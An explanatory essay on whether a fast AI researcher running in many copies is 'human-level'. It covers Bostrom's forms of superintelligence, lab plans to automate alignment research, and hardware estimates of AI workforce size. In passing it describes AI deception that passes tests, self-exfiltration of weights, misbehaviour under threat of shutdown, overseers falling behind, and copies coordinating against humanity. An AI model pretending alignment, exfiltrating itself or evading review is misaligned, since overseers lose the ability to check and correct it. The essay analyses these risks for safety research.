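# Is a fast AI researcher that runs in many copies still "human-level"?

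## What does "human-level" mean, and how can a human-level AI exceed humans?

Human-level AI usually means an AI that roughly matches a competent person across a wide range of mental tasks, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds people. The step between them is a central worry in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because nobody yet knows how to supervise a system much smarter than its supervisors. Several plans for solving this problem start with an AI that does alignment research about as well as a good human, then use it to help align its more capable successors. In a well-known example, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced that it would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale up the effort with "vast amounts of compute" (computing power).

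In a forum discussion of that announcement, one commenter asked what "human-level" was supposed to mean. It could mean that the system reasons in much the way a human researcher does, in which case it would get far more done than any human researcher because it runs faster and never stops for the night. Or it could mean that the system produces about as much as one human, with its speed, memory and long hours all counted in. The commenter suspected that people often hold both ideas at once.

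A person works perhaps 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an AI that equals that person hour for hour does the work of about four people by running nonstop, before any gain from thinking faster. An AI that needs all 168 hours to match one person's weekly output must be much worse than the person per hour. OpenAI's wording fits the hour-for-hour AI better, since the company plans to give its researcher vast computing power and so does not expect only one person's output from it.

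### Models, instances and agents

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, learned in training. The weights determine how the system responds to its input. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and working memory. Thousands of instances of the same model can run at the same time. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can pursue a goal by searching papers, writing code and starting experiments instead of answering a single question.

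*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives an example of alignment research. The failures include deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). A researcher proposes a way to train the failure out of a model and runs the experiment. The slow part is checking that the fix holds in situations unlike the training ones and has not eroded the model's general ability. The paper's automated alignment researchers, or AARs, are agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that repeat this process by themselves. Each one takes a single failure, reads earlier work and chooses a method. It then trains the target model for roughly half an hour on one graphics processor, looks at the scores on safety benchmarks, and tries again to raise them.

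*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches how such agents would fit into a larger programme. Many instances of one agent, Agent N, work with human researchers to align its more capable successor, Agent N+1. All the AI researchers are therefore copies of a single model, and ordinary terms like "smart" and "human-level" were not made to describe such a group.

### Three ways to be superintelligent

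Chapter 3 of philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) offers a better vocabulary. Bostrom uses the word "superintelligence" only for intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains, which rules out calculators and chess programs. He distinguishes three forms.

Bostrom's speed superintelligence has the full range of human mental abilities but works "much faster". He takes that to mean roughly "multiple orders of magnitude", so at least a hundred times faster. His example is a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a human brain in software, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

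A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Firms, academic communities and whole countries are ordinary collective intelligences. As an example of a superintelligent one, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein turns up once in every 10 billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at the same time. Nobody on MegaEarth has to be cleverer than the cleverest people here. But the bar is high, because humankind as a whole counts as a current cognitive system, and Bostrom says that a 50% rise in the world's population would come nowhere near it. He also warns that such a collective could invent most kinds of technology and still not be wise enough to take the precautions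 that would keep it from destroying itself.

Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, yet none of them can make long-term plans or reason abstractly as people can. Making elephants think faster, or adding more of them, would not close the gap. In his account, a quality superintelligence is at least as far above people in intelligence as people are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

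*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares the forms of superintelligence to the ways a baker can get better. The baker can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. The guide suggests that the collective form is less a separate kind of "better" than a way of working faster or doing better things. Bostrom himself thinks a collective could become a quality superintelligence if its members were so tightly integrated that they amounted to one large mind.

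### Direct and indirect reach

To describe what each form can do, Bostrom distinguishes between direct reach, the tasks a system can do itself, and indirect reach, the tasks it can do after first building better systems.

The three forms (speed, numbers and quality) differ in which problems they can solve directly, and Bostrom sees no definite ranking among them. Speed helps most when a task is a long chain of steps that must be done in order. Numbers help most when a task splits into parts that workers can do and check separately, or when it needs many kinds of skill and many points of view. Bostrom calls quality "in some vague sense" the most capable, because it could solve problems that the other two could not solve in practice, though people disagree about how far speed alone can go.

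Bostrom holds that the three forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach, meaning that whatever one can eventually get done, the others can too. His reason is that any of them could, given time, develop the technology to create the other two. For example, if a problem is too deep for a fast mind of human quality, that mind can do the research that produces a deeper mind, which can then solve the problem.

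Bostrom accepts that the same reasoning applies to present-day humanity, provided that people can build a superintelligence at all. He still considers the three forms of superintelligence much closer to one another than people are to any of them, because each could create the others sooner than people could create their first. Indirect reach therefore concerns what is eventually possible, and the practical difference is how long it takes to get there. The argument also does not establish that the better system would share its builder's goals. If it did not, it might never solve the builder's problem, however capable it was, which is the difficulty that alignment research aims to remove.

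A human-level AI may fall short of all three definitions of superintelligence and still have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, under the same condition that applies to people. Extra speed and extra copies would then mainly affect how long it takes.

### What training fixes and what the operator chooses

The quality of an AI instance's thinking, which includes its knowledge, judgement and ability to complete long tasks, comes mainly from training, and changing it substantially requires more training. The operator chooses the speed and number of copies when running the finished model, and increasing either requires more hardware.

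Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, trace this to the nature of digital computers. An operator can speed a computer up, slow it down or halt it for any length of time, and can copy a program exactly, including the state of its memory. If one instance has spent a month getting to know a problem, the operator can start a hundred more that already know it. People cannot do anything like this. As Bostrom notes, each new human arrives helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned. In Daniel Filan's interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's alignment effort, put the attraction bluntly: "buy more GPUs and then you have more AI". (GPUs are the processors that run most AI models.)

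The line between training and settings is not perfectly sharp, because an operator can let current models "think" for longer before they answer, and the extra computing power often makes the answer better. Genewein and colleagues list longer and more parallel thinking among the advantages that grow with computing power, even if the returns diminish. Bostrom concedes in a note that speed and quality are hard to tell apart in AI systems that do not imitate the brain. Still, the distinction is clear enough to allow two separate measurements.

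Per-instance capability is what one copy can do, judged by the quality of its work and the length of the tasks it can finish. Aggregate output is the work that all copies together produce in a given period of calendar time. If an operator buys ten times the hardware and runs ten times as many copies, the labour available each week goes up tenfold, but per-instance capability stays the same, so a test of a single copy would give the same score as before.

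### One workforce under several labels

Take a company that runs 1,000 instances of one model. Each instance has the judgement of a good human researcher and works at 20 times a human's weekly pace, round-the-clock work included. The labour available each week is then

1,000 instances × 20 researcher-weeks = 20,000 researcher-weeks,

or about 385 researcher-years. If a human week is 40 hours, working all 168 accounts for a factor of 4.2, so each instance thinks a little less than five times as fast as a person. None of this is extravagant by the standards of the plans. Leike told Filan that automated researchers might do thousands of years of equivalent work every week. The figure of 20,000 counts labour, of course, and 20,000 weeks of labour need not bring 20,000 times as many discoveries.

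Is this workforce human-level? The answer changes with the measure:

| Measure | What it compares | The 1,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks like a human researcher | One instance's judgement with a good researcher's | Human-level |
| Produces what a human researcher produces | Work done in a week | Superhuman: 20 people's labour per instance, 20,000 people's in all |
| Speed superintelligence (Bostrom) | Pace of a human-quality mind; a factor of 100 or more | Falls short at 20 |
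| Collective superintelligence (Bostrom) | Joint performance with that of any current system, in many general domains | Falls short |
| Quality superintelligence (Bostrom) | Depth of thought with that of humans | Falls short, by construction |
| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | The whole system with tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Falls short, by about a factor of ten in labour |

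The commenter's question is awkward to answer using the row on weekly production, because total output depends on how many copies of the model the operator runs. If one copy matches one person's total output, two copies do two people's work, though the model hasn't changed. "Human-level" in this sense can describe a particular deployment but hardly a model.

Whether a fast AI researcher counts as a speed superintelligence depends on what "much" means in Bostrom's phrase "much faster". In *Misnaming and Other Issues with OpenAI's "Human Level" Superintelligence Hierarchy*, David Manheim (2024) argued that parts of a five-level scale, which OpenAI reportedly used in-house to track progress towards human-level AI, already describe superintelligence in Bostrom's terms. A system that solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and far faster, would arguably be a speed superintelligence,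 and the top level, an AI that does the work of a whole organisation, would correspond to collective superintelligence. The point about speed relies on Bostrom's looser opening phrase, a mind like a human one "but faster". A factor of 20 is too small under his formal definition, but if the hardware allowed it, the company could raise the speedup to several hundred and meet that definition without retraining the model.

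The collective case is closer than the table suggests. Twenty thousand researchers are about as many people as a large corporation employs, far fewer than all of humanity, so they don't meet Bostrom's condition. In alignment research, they could plausibly outweigh all the current human effort, since Leike described that community as small next to the one making AI more capable. But Bostrom requires many general domains, and alignment research is only one field.

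Genewein and colleagues call human-level AI "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They note that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances, and they set the bar for superintelligence high to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives. The system must reliably outperform, on virtually any task, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 expert-years of work in one year, while the 1,000 instances supply 20,000.

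That leaves a wide gap between the two labels, and the workforce falls within it. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would already be a kind of superintelligence between their two terms, but they choose not to name it. Bostrom's next chapter has a similar gap between a "human baseline" (the abilities of a representative adult with modern information and tools) and a "civilization baseline" (the combined abilities of all humanity).

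Real systems are even harder to classify because they are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. In 2023, Leike described language models as vastly better at translation and knowing facts, and significantly worse at arithmetic. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a critic of OpenAI's plan doubted for this reason that a "human-level" researcher could exist.

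## What do plans to hand alignment research to human-level AI promise?

These plans do not need an AI that matches people at everything, so the uneven abilities of real systems are less of an obstacle than they seem. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), an early statement of the strategy, calls only for "narrower" systems with human-level abilities in the fields that alignment research draws on. OpenAI expected such systems to be easier to align than general-purpose ones or ones much smarter than people.

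The strategy is a bootstrapping plan, and it has four steps.

1. Train an AI that does alignment research about as well as a good human, and align it well enough to trust it with that work.
2. Run it on a great deal of hardware, so that it does far more research than a human team could.
3. Have it work out how to align a somewhat more capable model.
4. Pass the research on to that model, and repeat until the methods are good enough for a superintelligence.

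Under Leike's plan, each generation of AI would solve only part of the problem. He told Filan in 2023 that he expected the first automated researchers to work out how to align the next version of themselves before they started on superintelligence. That version could then bring "even more brain power" to the problem. To align the first researcher, he had in mind extending existing training methods, in which people rate a model's answers and the training favours the answers they prefer. He thought the methods for a superintelligence would look quite different and hoped some would come with mathematical guarantees, though he admitted that nobody knew what those methods would be.

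The hard part of step 1 is knowing whether it has worked. Leike told Rob Wiblin (2023) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a model that wants to help and one that only pretends to look exactly the same while people are watching. His team therefore planned to use some methods for training and others only for testing, so that the model could not just learn to pass the tests. He also proposed to Filan that developers measure how good a model is at dangerous things, such as lying consistently or copying its own weights out of the company's control, and compare that with how much it helps alignment research.

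Tests of that kind measure what a single copy can do, so the number of copies doesn't affect the score. Leike did see a danger in the amount of work, because a system that does more than anyone can look at has more opportunity to deceive people. But the measurements he described to Filan would not detect that danger, because they test the model's skills.

### From a minimum viable product to Superalignment

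In 2022, Leike called the goal of step 1 a "minimum viable product" for alignment, borrowing the software term for the simplest version of a product that is worth using. He meant an AI just aligned enough to speed up the work of aligning more capable ones. He argued that it did not have to be smarter than the best human experts, partly because machines can work much faster than people and try more things at once. The plan thus relied on speed and number from the start to make up for intelligence that the system would not have.

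The OpenAI document of the same year, which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, describes a plan to build a system that makes "faster and better alignment research progress than humans can". The three expected people to spend more and more of their time reviewing the AI's research, because they thought evaluating such research is much easier than producing it. Human-level ability alone does not explain why the AI would do better than people, and OpenAI did not say where the extra progress would come from. The obvious candidates are the AI's speed and the number of copies, at least until a more capable generation takes over.

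Leike and his co-authors also listed reasons why the plan might fail. The most serious was that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless they were aligned. People would then have to solve much of the alignment problem before they got any help from models.

In 2023, OpenAI started the Superalignment team and set itself four years to solve the core technical problems of alignment. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the effort. Leike told Wiblin that the system to align would be "roughly as smart as the smartest humans who are doing alignment research", which describes a single copy. Once the team had it, he said, it would make sense to spend an enormous amount of computing power on running it "a lot", and alignment would then progress very quickly. That prediction is about the system's total output.

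In the interview with Filan, he said you would want to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks to get a lot of work out of the system, because that gives "effectively 10x, 100x, 1,000x as much research output". These multipliers follow if the automated tasks take up none of the researchers' time. Someone who used to do all of the work and now does one task in a hundred can get through a hundred times as many projects. Automating 90% of the work gives a factor of 10, and automating 99.9% gives a factor of 1,000. The multiplier therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks, and on whether they stay as small a part of the job as they were before.

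Leike made a larger promise when Filan asked about fast takeoff, a rapid jump in AI capabilities that might take only weeks or months. Leike thought this was reasonably likely, and said a good way to keep up would be to have automated researchers that do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". The 1,000 instances from the previous section would do only 385 researcher-years of work a week, and reaching even 1,000 would take about 2,600 instances. This promise does not require any one copy to be cleverer than a good human researcher.

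Yet Leike also pictured a superintelligence as vastly smarter than people, possibly much faster, and able to run in parallel and collaborate with "many, many copies of itself". The automated researcher would be fast and numerous too, so in this account it differs from a superintelligence only in how smart each copy is. If speed and number can themselves make a system hard to supervise, the researcher would pose part of the problem it is meant to solve.

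### Carlsmith's alignment MVP

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) defined Leike's idea more strictly in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He uses "alignment MVP" to mean AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research "at or above the level of top human experts". A system that only speeds up human researchers would not qualify.

Carlsmith compares two ways people could reach an aligned superintelligence: doing all the research themselves, or building an alignment MVP and continuing with its help. He argues that if they can succeed alone, they can also succeed with an MVP. An aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, and weaker systems plausibly would too, so the MVP is no harder to build than the superintelligence. People who could finish the research alone could also finish it with the MVP's help.

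He then suggests, more boldly, that the MVP route might be available even if people could never do the job alone. In a footnote he says that this makes most sense if the MVP is at least somewhat better than top humans at alignment research. If it is "merely more efficient", it provides "only a speed-up, rather than a more fundamental advantage". The 1,000 instances have only the judgement of a good human researcher, so by this standard they offer only a speed-up. They might still build something better than themselves, but the bootstrapping plan has to show that they can do so safely.

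A speed-up alone could matter a great deal. Carlsmith wants to automate alignment research mainly because human researchers are slow and scarce, while AI labour could make AI more capable very fast. He thinks it's reasonable to assume that alignment MVPs would be faster and easier to multiply than people. But he says developers could have an alignment MVP and still fail because they ran out of time or gave the work too little computing power, money or attention from their leaders.

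Carlsmith would first automate empirical alignment research, where experiments help show whether an idea is right. Conceptual research, such as working out threat models or an overall safety strategy, is harder to automate because people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. He hopes that "a huge amount" of automated empirical work could improve the methods for judging conceptual research. The aggregate output could therefore also improve safety, if people can first trust the empirical work.

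### The plan in 2026

By January 2026, when he published *Alignment is not solved*, Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic than he had ever been, partly because of results from an automated test. In the test, an AI agent puts a model into a tempting scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. Leike calls the test very imperfect but the best that Anthropic has. Because it examines a model's behavior in one scenario at a time, it provides evidence about single instances but little about a large workforce.

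Leike also thought that the automated alignment researcher was in sight. Claude was already writing almost all of the research code, and it had passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team gives to job candidates. It might still lack research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing. Leike suggested letting the models try many things, including ones that a person with better taste would skip, then filtering the findings and having the models replicate the most interesting ones many times. The extra work from many copies would make up for a weakness in each copy. This approach depends on telling good findings from bad ones, which itself takes some taste.

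By then OpenAI had set dates for its own version. The Information reported in 2025 that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected AI to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target. OpenAI defines a "research intern" as an AI that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

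The definition sets a standard for each instance, since it concerns the kind and length of task and not the number of interns. The most direct evidence that agents meet it is their success rates on tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them, grouped by how long a person would need. These rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over that period people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The definition allows for human direction, though this suggests that the intern needs a good deal of it. Most of the other figures in the announcement measure the whole research organisation's use of agents and its output of code and experiments, which can rise without any change in what one agent can do.

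OpenAI's next target, due by March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment. The company says such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". In 2022 it had hoped that narrower systems would be enough for alignment research. Because the newer target is one system for both jobs, it can speed up alignment research but also the AI progress that alignment has to keep up with.

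Leike had given two replies to this worry in the interview with Filan. The first was that large training runs take months, so the automated researcher would have time to be useful before a much more capable model arrived. The second was that if AI helped alignment and capabilities researchers equally, alignment would gain more because it had fewer people to begin with. The second reply holds only if alignment gets a fair share of the AI labour, but a company could easily run many more copies on capabilities than on alignment.

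In *An Alien Mind*, published the same day as the intern announcement, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI's first priority is to build the automated researcher, work with it on the alignment problem, and find ways for people to stay involved as AI improves itself. He also expects that a few people with a large computer will be able to do what would once have taken thousands of experts. Leike had offered output on this scale as a way for alignment to keep up, but Pachocki warns that it could concentrate power in very few hands.

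OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. OpenAI's Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

### Two arguments and their missing premises

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike condensed the case for the plan into two sentences. Written out, they become two arguments:

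1. The usefulness argument: people could work out how to align a superintelligence. A human-level automated researcher can do the alignment research that people can do. So a human-level automated researcher could work out how to align a superintelligence.
2. The safety argument: people can read and understand alignment research at their own level, since it is their own field. A human-level automated researcher works at that level. So people will be able to read and understand what it does, and they don't yet have to supervise something much smarter than themselves.

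The usefulness argument starts from a whole field of people working for as long as it takes, but its conclusion is about a single researcher. One good researcher at human speed might need centuries to do what a field can do, which would be too late if a superintelligence arrived in the meantime. To get a solution in time, the plan has to assume that a mind of human quality gets through a hard problem much sooner when it runs faster, and that thousands of copies of one researcher can do the work of a field full of different people. Leike's sentence includes neither assumption. Even if both are true, the research must also be limited more by labour than by anything else, such as hardware for experiments.

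Carlsmith also raises the possibility that no amount of research at the level of top humans would solve the alignment problem, even if the researchers first built a series of more capable systems short of superintelligence. One reason for concern is that experts disagree about which of today's alignment research is any good. This may pass, since the field is young. But if they would still disagree after vastly more research, then some of them, possibly including those who make the decisions, would still be wrong. It's hard to see how running the same quality of researcher faster, or in more copies, would help with that.

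If the doubt is right, Carlsmith sees two options: never build superintelligence, or find a way to enhance human researchers, for instance through whole brain emulation. He adds that anyone who expects alignment MVPs to fail needs to explain why enhanced humans would succeed.

The safety argument has gaps of the same kind. Leike told Filan in 2023 that if the AI workforce amounted to millions of human equivalents, "there's no way you'll be able to look at all of it". He was explaining why human feedback alone would not be enough and why he wanted AI assistants to help people evaluate the work. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2026, because people may be able to understand any one piece of research without having time to read all of it. But the safety argument requires both. It depends on a premise about speed, that reviewers can keep up with the research as it arrives, and a premise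 about number, that people who understand the separate pieces also understand what they add up to. Neither premise is obvious when 20,000 researcher-weeks of labour go into the research every week.

Carlsmith observes that when people review a colleague's work, they often have good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to do good research. They may not have the same evidence about an AI, even one running as a single slow copy, so they would have to be convinced by the work itself.

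How much of this matters depends on what people still do once the automated researchers are running. Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in making sure the research is safe or good. A company can have an alignment MVP long before that point. Human supervision could in principle still contribute to safety even if the AI researchers were significantly better than people.

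Supervision takes time, though, and the usefulness argument depends on saving time. If a person has to approve each result before the next piece of work begins, the research can go no faster than the reviewers. Carlsmith suggests that the AI researchers could keep working while people evaluate their results and step in only if they find a problem. That would keep most of the speed, but as he notes, people would have to find the problem before it was too late. If the reviewers fell far enough behind, the company would in effect have handed the research to the AIs, whether or not it had decided to.

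## How fast could AI researchers run, and how many at once?

How far human reviewers would fall behind depends on how much work the AI researchers can do in a week, which depends first of all on the company's hardware. A language model writes out its reasoning and then its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A company that knows how many tokens its hardware can produce per second can estimate how many AI researchers it can run, and how fast.

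### From tokens to researchers

Suppose the whole fleet produces C tokens a second. Suppose also that one copy, running nonstop, must produce r tokens a second to get through a human researcher's weekly work in a week. The fleet then does the work of C ÷ r researchers. With C at 200,000 and r at 10, that comes to

200,000 ÷ 10 = 20,000 researchers.

The operator could use the tokens to run 20,000 copies at 10 tokens a second, each matching a person's weekly pace; 4,000 copies at 50 tokens a second, each working at five times that pace; or 1,000 copies at 200 tokens a second, each working at 20 times that pace, as in the earlier example. All three fleets supply 20,000 researcher-weeks of labour a week.

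The value of r is a shaky assumption. Ten tokens a second comes to about 6 million tokens in a week of nonstop running, or 1.2 million for each of a person's five working days. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates the tokens in a human workday in two ways. One uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The other uses software tasks from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so a full day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million.

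The assumed 1.2 million tokens a day is therefore near the low end of what GPT-5 needed, but five times the figure for human thought. The same fleet would do the work of about 100,000 researchers at 240,000 tokens a day, or 3,000 at 8 million.

### Why speed costs extra

So far, C has stayed at 200,000 however the operator divided it, but in practice it falls as each copy gets faster. Erdil (2025) explains why in detail in *Inference Economics of Language Models*. For each new token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. One reading can serve many users' requests, so providers process requests in batches. A bigger batch uses less chip time per token, but each user waits longer for the next token.

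Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. In an idealised version with up to about 870 users, the rack needs

869 + 0.5 × (number of users) milliseconds

to write 1,000 tokens for every user. Nearly all of the 869 milliseconds goes on reading weights, which takes as long for one user as for 800. With 800 users, each gets about 790 tokens a second and the rack produces 630,000. With 100 users, each gets about 1,090 tokens a second, but the rack produces only 109,000. Each copy runs 38% faster, and the operator loses more than four-fifths of the labour. Real racks are a good deal slower (the idealised version was about five times too optimistic, on average, against benchmark runs), but they face the same trade-off.

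A provider can also spread one copy over more chips. Each chip then has less of the model to read, but the chips must exchange partial results at every step. In Erdil's simplest version, the time per token on N chips is

a × (√N − 1) + b ÷ N,

where b is the time one chip would need to read the whole model and a reflects the delay in passing messages between chips. As N grows, the reading time shrinks and the messaging time grows, so beyond some number of chips, adding more makes the model slower, however much the provider is willing to pay. For a model of GPT-4's reported size on Nvidia's H100 chips, Erdil puts that point at 173 chips and 56 tokens a second. The shortest possible time per token also grows roughly with the square root of the model's size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. If a developer makes its model cleverer by making it larger, each copy slows down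 unless the chips improve too.

Customers can see the trade-off in current prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a standard price of $8 per million input tokens (what the model reads) and $40 per million output tokens (what it writes). A "fast mode" runs the model up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price. OpenAI offers the same deal on GPT-5.6 Sol, which costs $4 and $20 at the standard rate and $8 and $40 in OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*.

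If a company can afford to run 1,000 copies at standard speed, the same budget runs only 200 in fast mode, because each token costs twice as much and each copy uses tokens 2.5 times as quickly. Those 200 copies do the work of 500 standard ones, so the company gives up half its labour for the speed. Fast mode was more expensive when Anthropic launched it for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at six times the normal price for the same 2.5-fold speedup (Willison, 2026). At that price, the budget would have run about 67 copies, doing a sixth of the work of the original 1,000.

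In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that writes up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. These figures imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. The fast version runs on Cerebras chips. Er (2026) wrote in Cerebras's *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that only selected customers would have access at first. The table uses three estimates of the tokens in a researcher-week to show how many times a person's weekly pace one copy would reach if it wrote without pausing.

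| GPT-5.6 Sol | Tokens a second | 1.2 million tokens a researcher-week (human thought) | 6 million (r = 10) | 40 million (GPT-5 at its most long-winded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 54 | 27× | 5× | 0.8× |
| Fast mode | up to about 134 | 67× | 13× | 2× |
| Ultrafast | up to 750 | 378× | 75× | 11× |

At r = 10, the 20-fold pace of the 1,000 instances is between the speeds of fast mode and Ultrafast, so it needs no new hardware. Even Ultrafast does not reach Bostrom's hundredfold threshold for a speed superintelligence at r = 10, but it easily exceeds that threshold with the lightest estimate.

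If r = 10 is right, the labour is also cheap. Twenty thousand researcher-weeks take about 121 billion output tokens, which cost $4.8 million at Fable 5.2's standard price. For coding agents, Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for each output token, with 80% of the input at the steep discount for recently processed text. On those assumptions, input adds about $5.3 million, bringing the total to about $500 per researcher-week. Fast mode would double the cost.

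### How many copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a well-known estimate of the number of copies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes. He supposed that an AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036. He took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power such an AI would need to train and to run. The calculation goes like this:

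1. Training the system takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second.
3. The computing power that went into training could therefore run copies for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds in total, or about 300 million years.

That is about 300 million copies running nonstop for a year. Karnofsky estimated that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google and 5–10% of the world's working-age population, enough in his view to threaten humanity if the copies worked together against it. The count depends only on the ratio of training cost to running cost, so a company that can afford to train such a system can probably afford to run a great many copies of it.

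By 2025, researchers could use figures for existing models instead of guesses about future systems. Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on ChatGPT's message traffic was about 20 trillion. Denain and colleagues used a median of 19 trillion and divided it by the tokens in a human workday to get about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. These workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do.

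They also applied the older method to the same hardware. It gives only about 100,000 workers if the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate, and would give about a million with Karnofsky's lower figure of 10¹⁴. Counting tokens therefore gives several times more workers on the same chips than his method would. The total for OpenAI is far below his 300 million because all the chips OpenAI used to run models in 2025 would have needed more than 200 years to perform 10³⁰ operations.

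Other estimates are lower. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) put the worldwide figure at 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026. It allowed each one 57.6 million output tokens a month, or about 2.9 million per working day. That's close to the 2.7 million that the OpenAI median implies, so the gap comes mostly from different estimates of the total token supply. One of the blog's three methods started from AI providers' revenue, which reflects what customers pay for rather than what the chips could produce.

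Epoch AI has the more careful estimate of token supply. It estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second running a model like Kimi K2.6. The low figure is for requests with very long inputs, which are common in agents' work. At r = 10, that is enough for 50 million to 2 billion researchers. With GPT-5's heaviest token use, the low end drops to about 7.6 million. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. But Kimi K2.6 is weaker than the best models, which are probably larger and would produce fewer tokens on the same chips.

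The 1,000 instances are few by comparison. With very long inputs, an average rack in the estimate produces about 10,000 tokens a second, so producing 200,000 tokens a second would take about 20 racks, or roughly 1,400 chips. The estimate assumes each copy runs at an ordinary speed, so the company would need more chips to run each one at 200 tokens a second.

Two years earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had forecast a much larger workforce. The "powerful AI" he described in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, so its quality goes beyond human-level. He expected that by about 2027 the hardware used for training could run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based that speed on estimates that AI could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. If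 a page has 500 words, the writing speed is 1,500 words a minute, only four times the figure that Denain and colleagues use for human thought. Nonstop work raises the weekly pace to about 17 times a person's, near the bottom of his range.

Running a million copies is more plausible than running each at 100 times human pace. At r = 10, a million copies working at 10 times human pace need 100 million tokens a second. If Blackwell-class capacity for long inputs keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, it will reach about 6 billion tokens a second by the end of 2027, and the million copies would use less than 2% of it. At 100 times human pace they would use about a sixth, but each copy would have to write 1,000 tokens a second, which is faster than Ultrafast.

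In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei imagined an even larger group, a country of 50 million geniuses that can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. At r = 10, they would need 5 billion tokens a second, most of the projected supply. He presented this as an analogy for national security planners, so the 50 million should not be read as an estimate.

### How long agents take

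These calculations all treat token output as a measure of work done. Timing agents and people on the same research tasks would help check them, but the best-known tests measure whether agents succeed. METR picks tasks by how long they take a person and checks whether the AI can complete them, and OpenAI also reports success rates for its research agents. An agent could do well on these tests and still take longer than a person.

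Token counts allow a rough estimate of an agent's speed. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did for tasks that take a person an hour, between 100,000 and 1 million depending on the task. At standard speed, it would write 100,000 tokens in about half an hour, but 1 million would take it more than five hours. On Ultrafast, the same tasks would take between 2 and 22 minutes.

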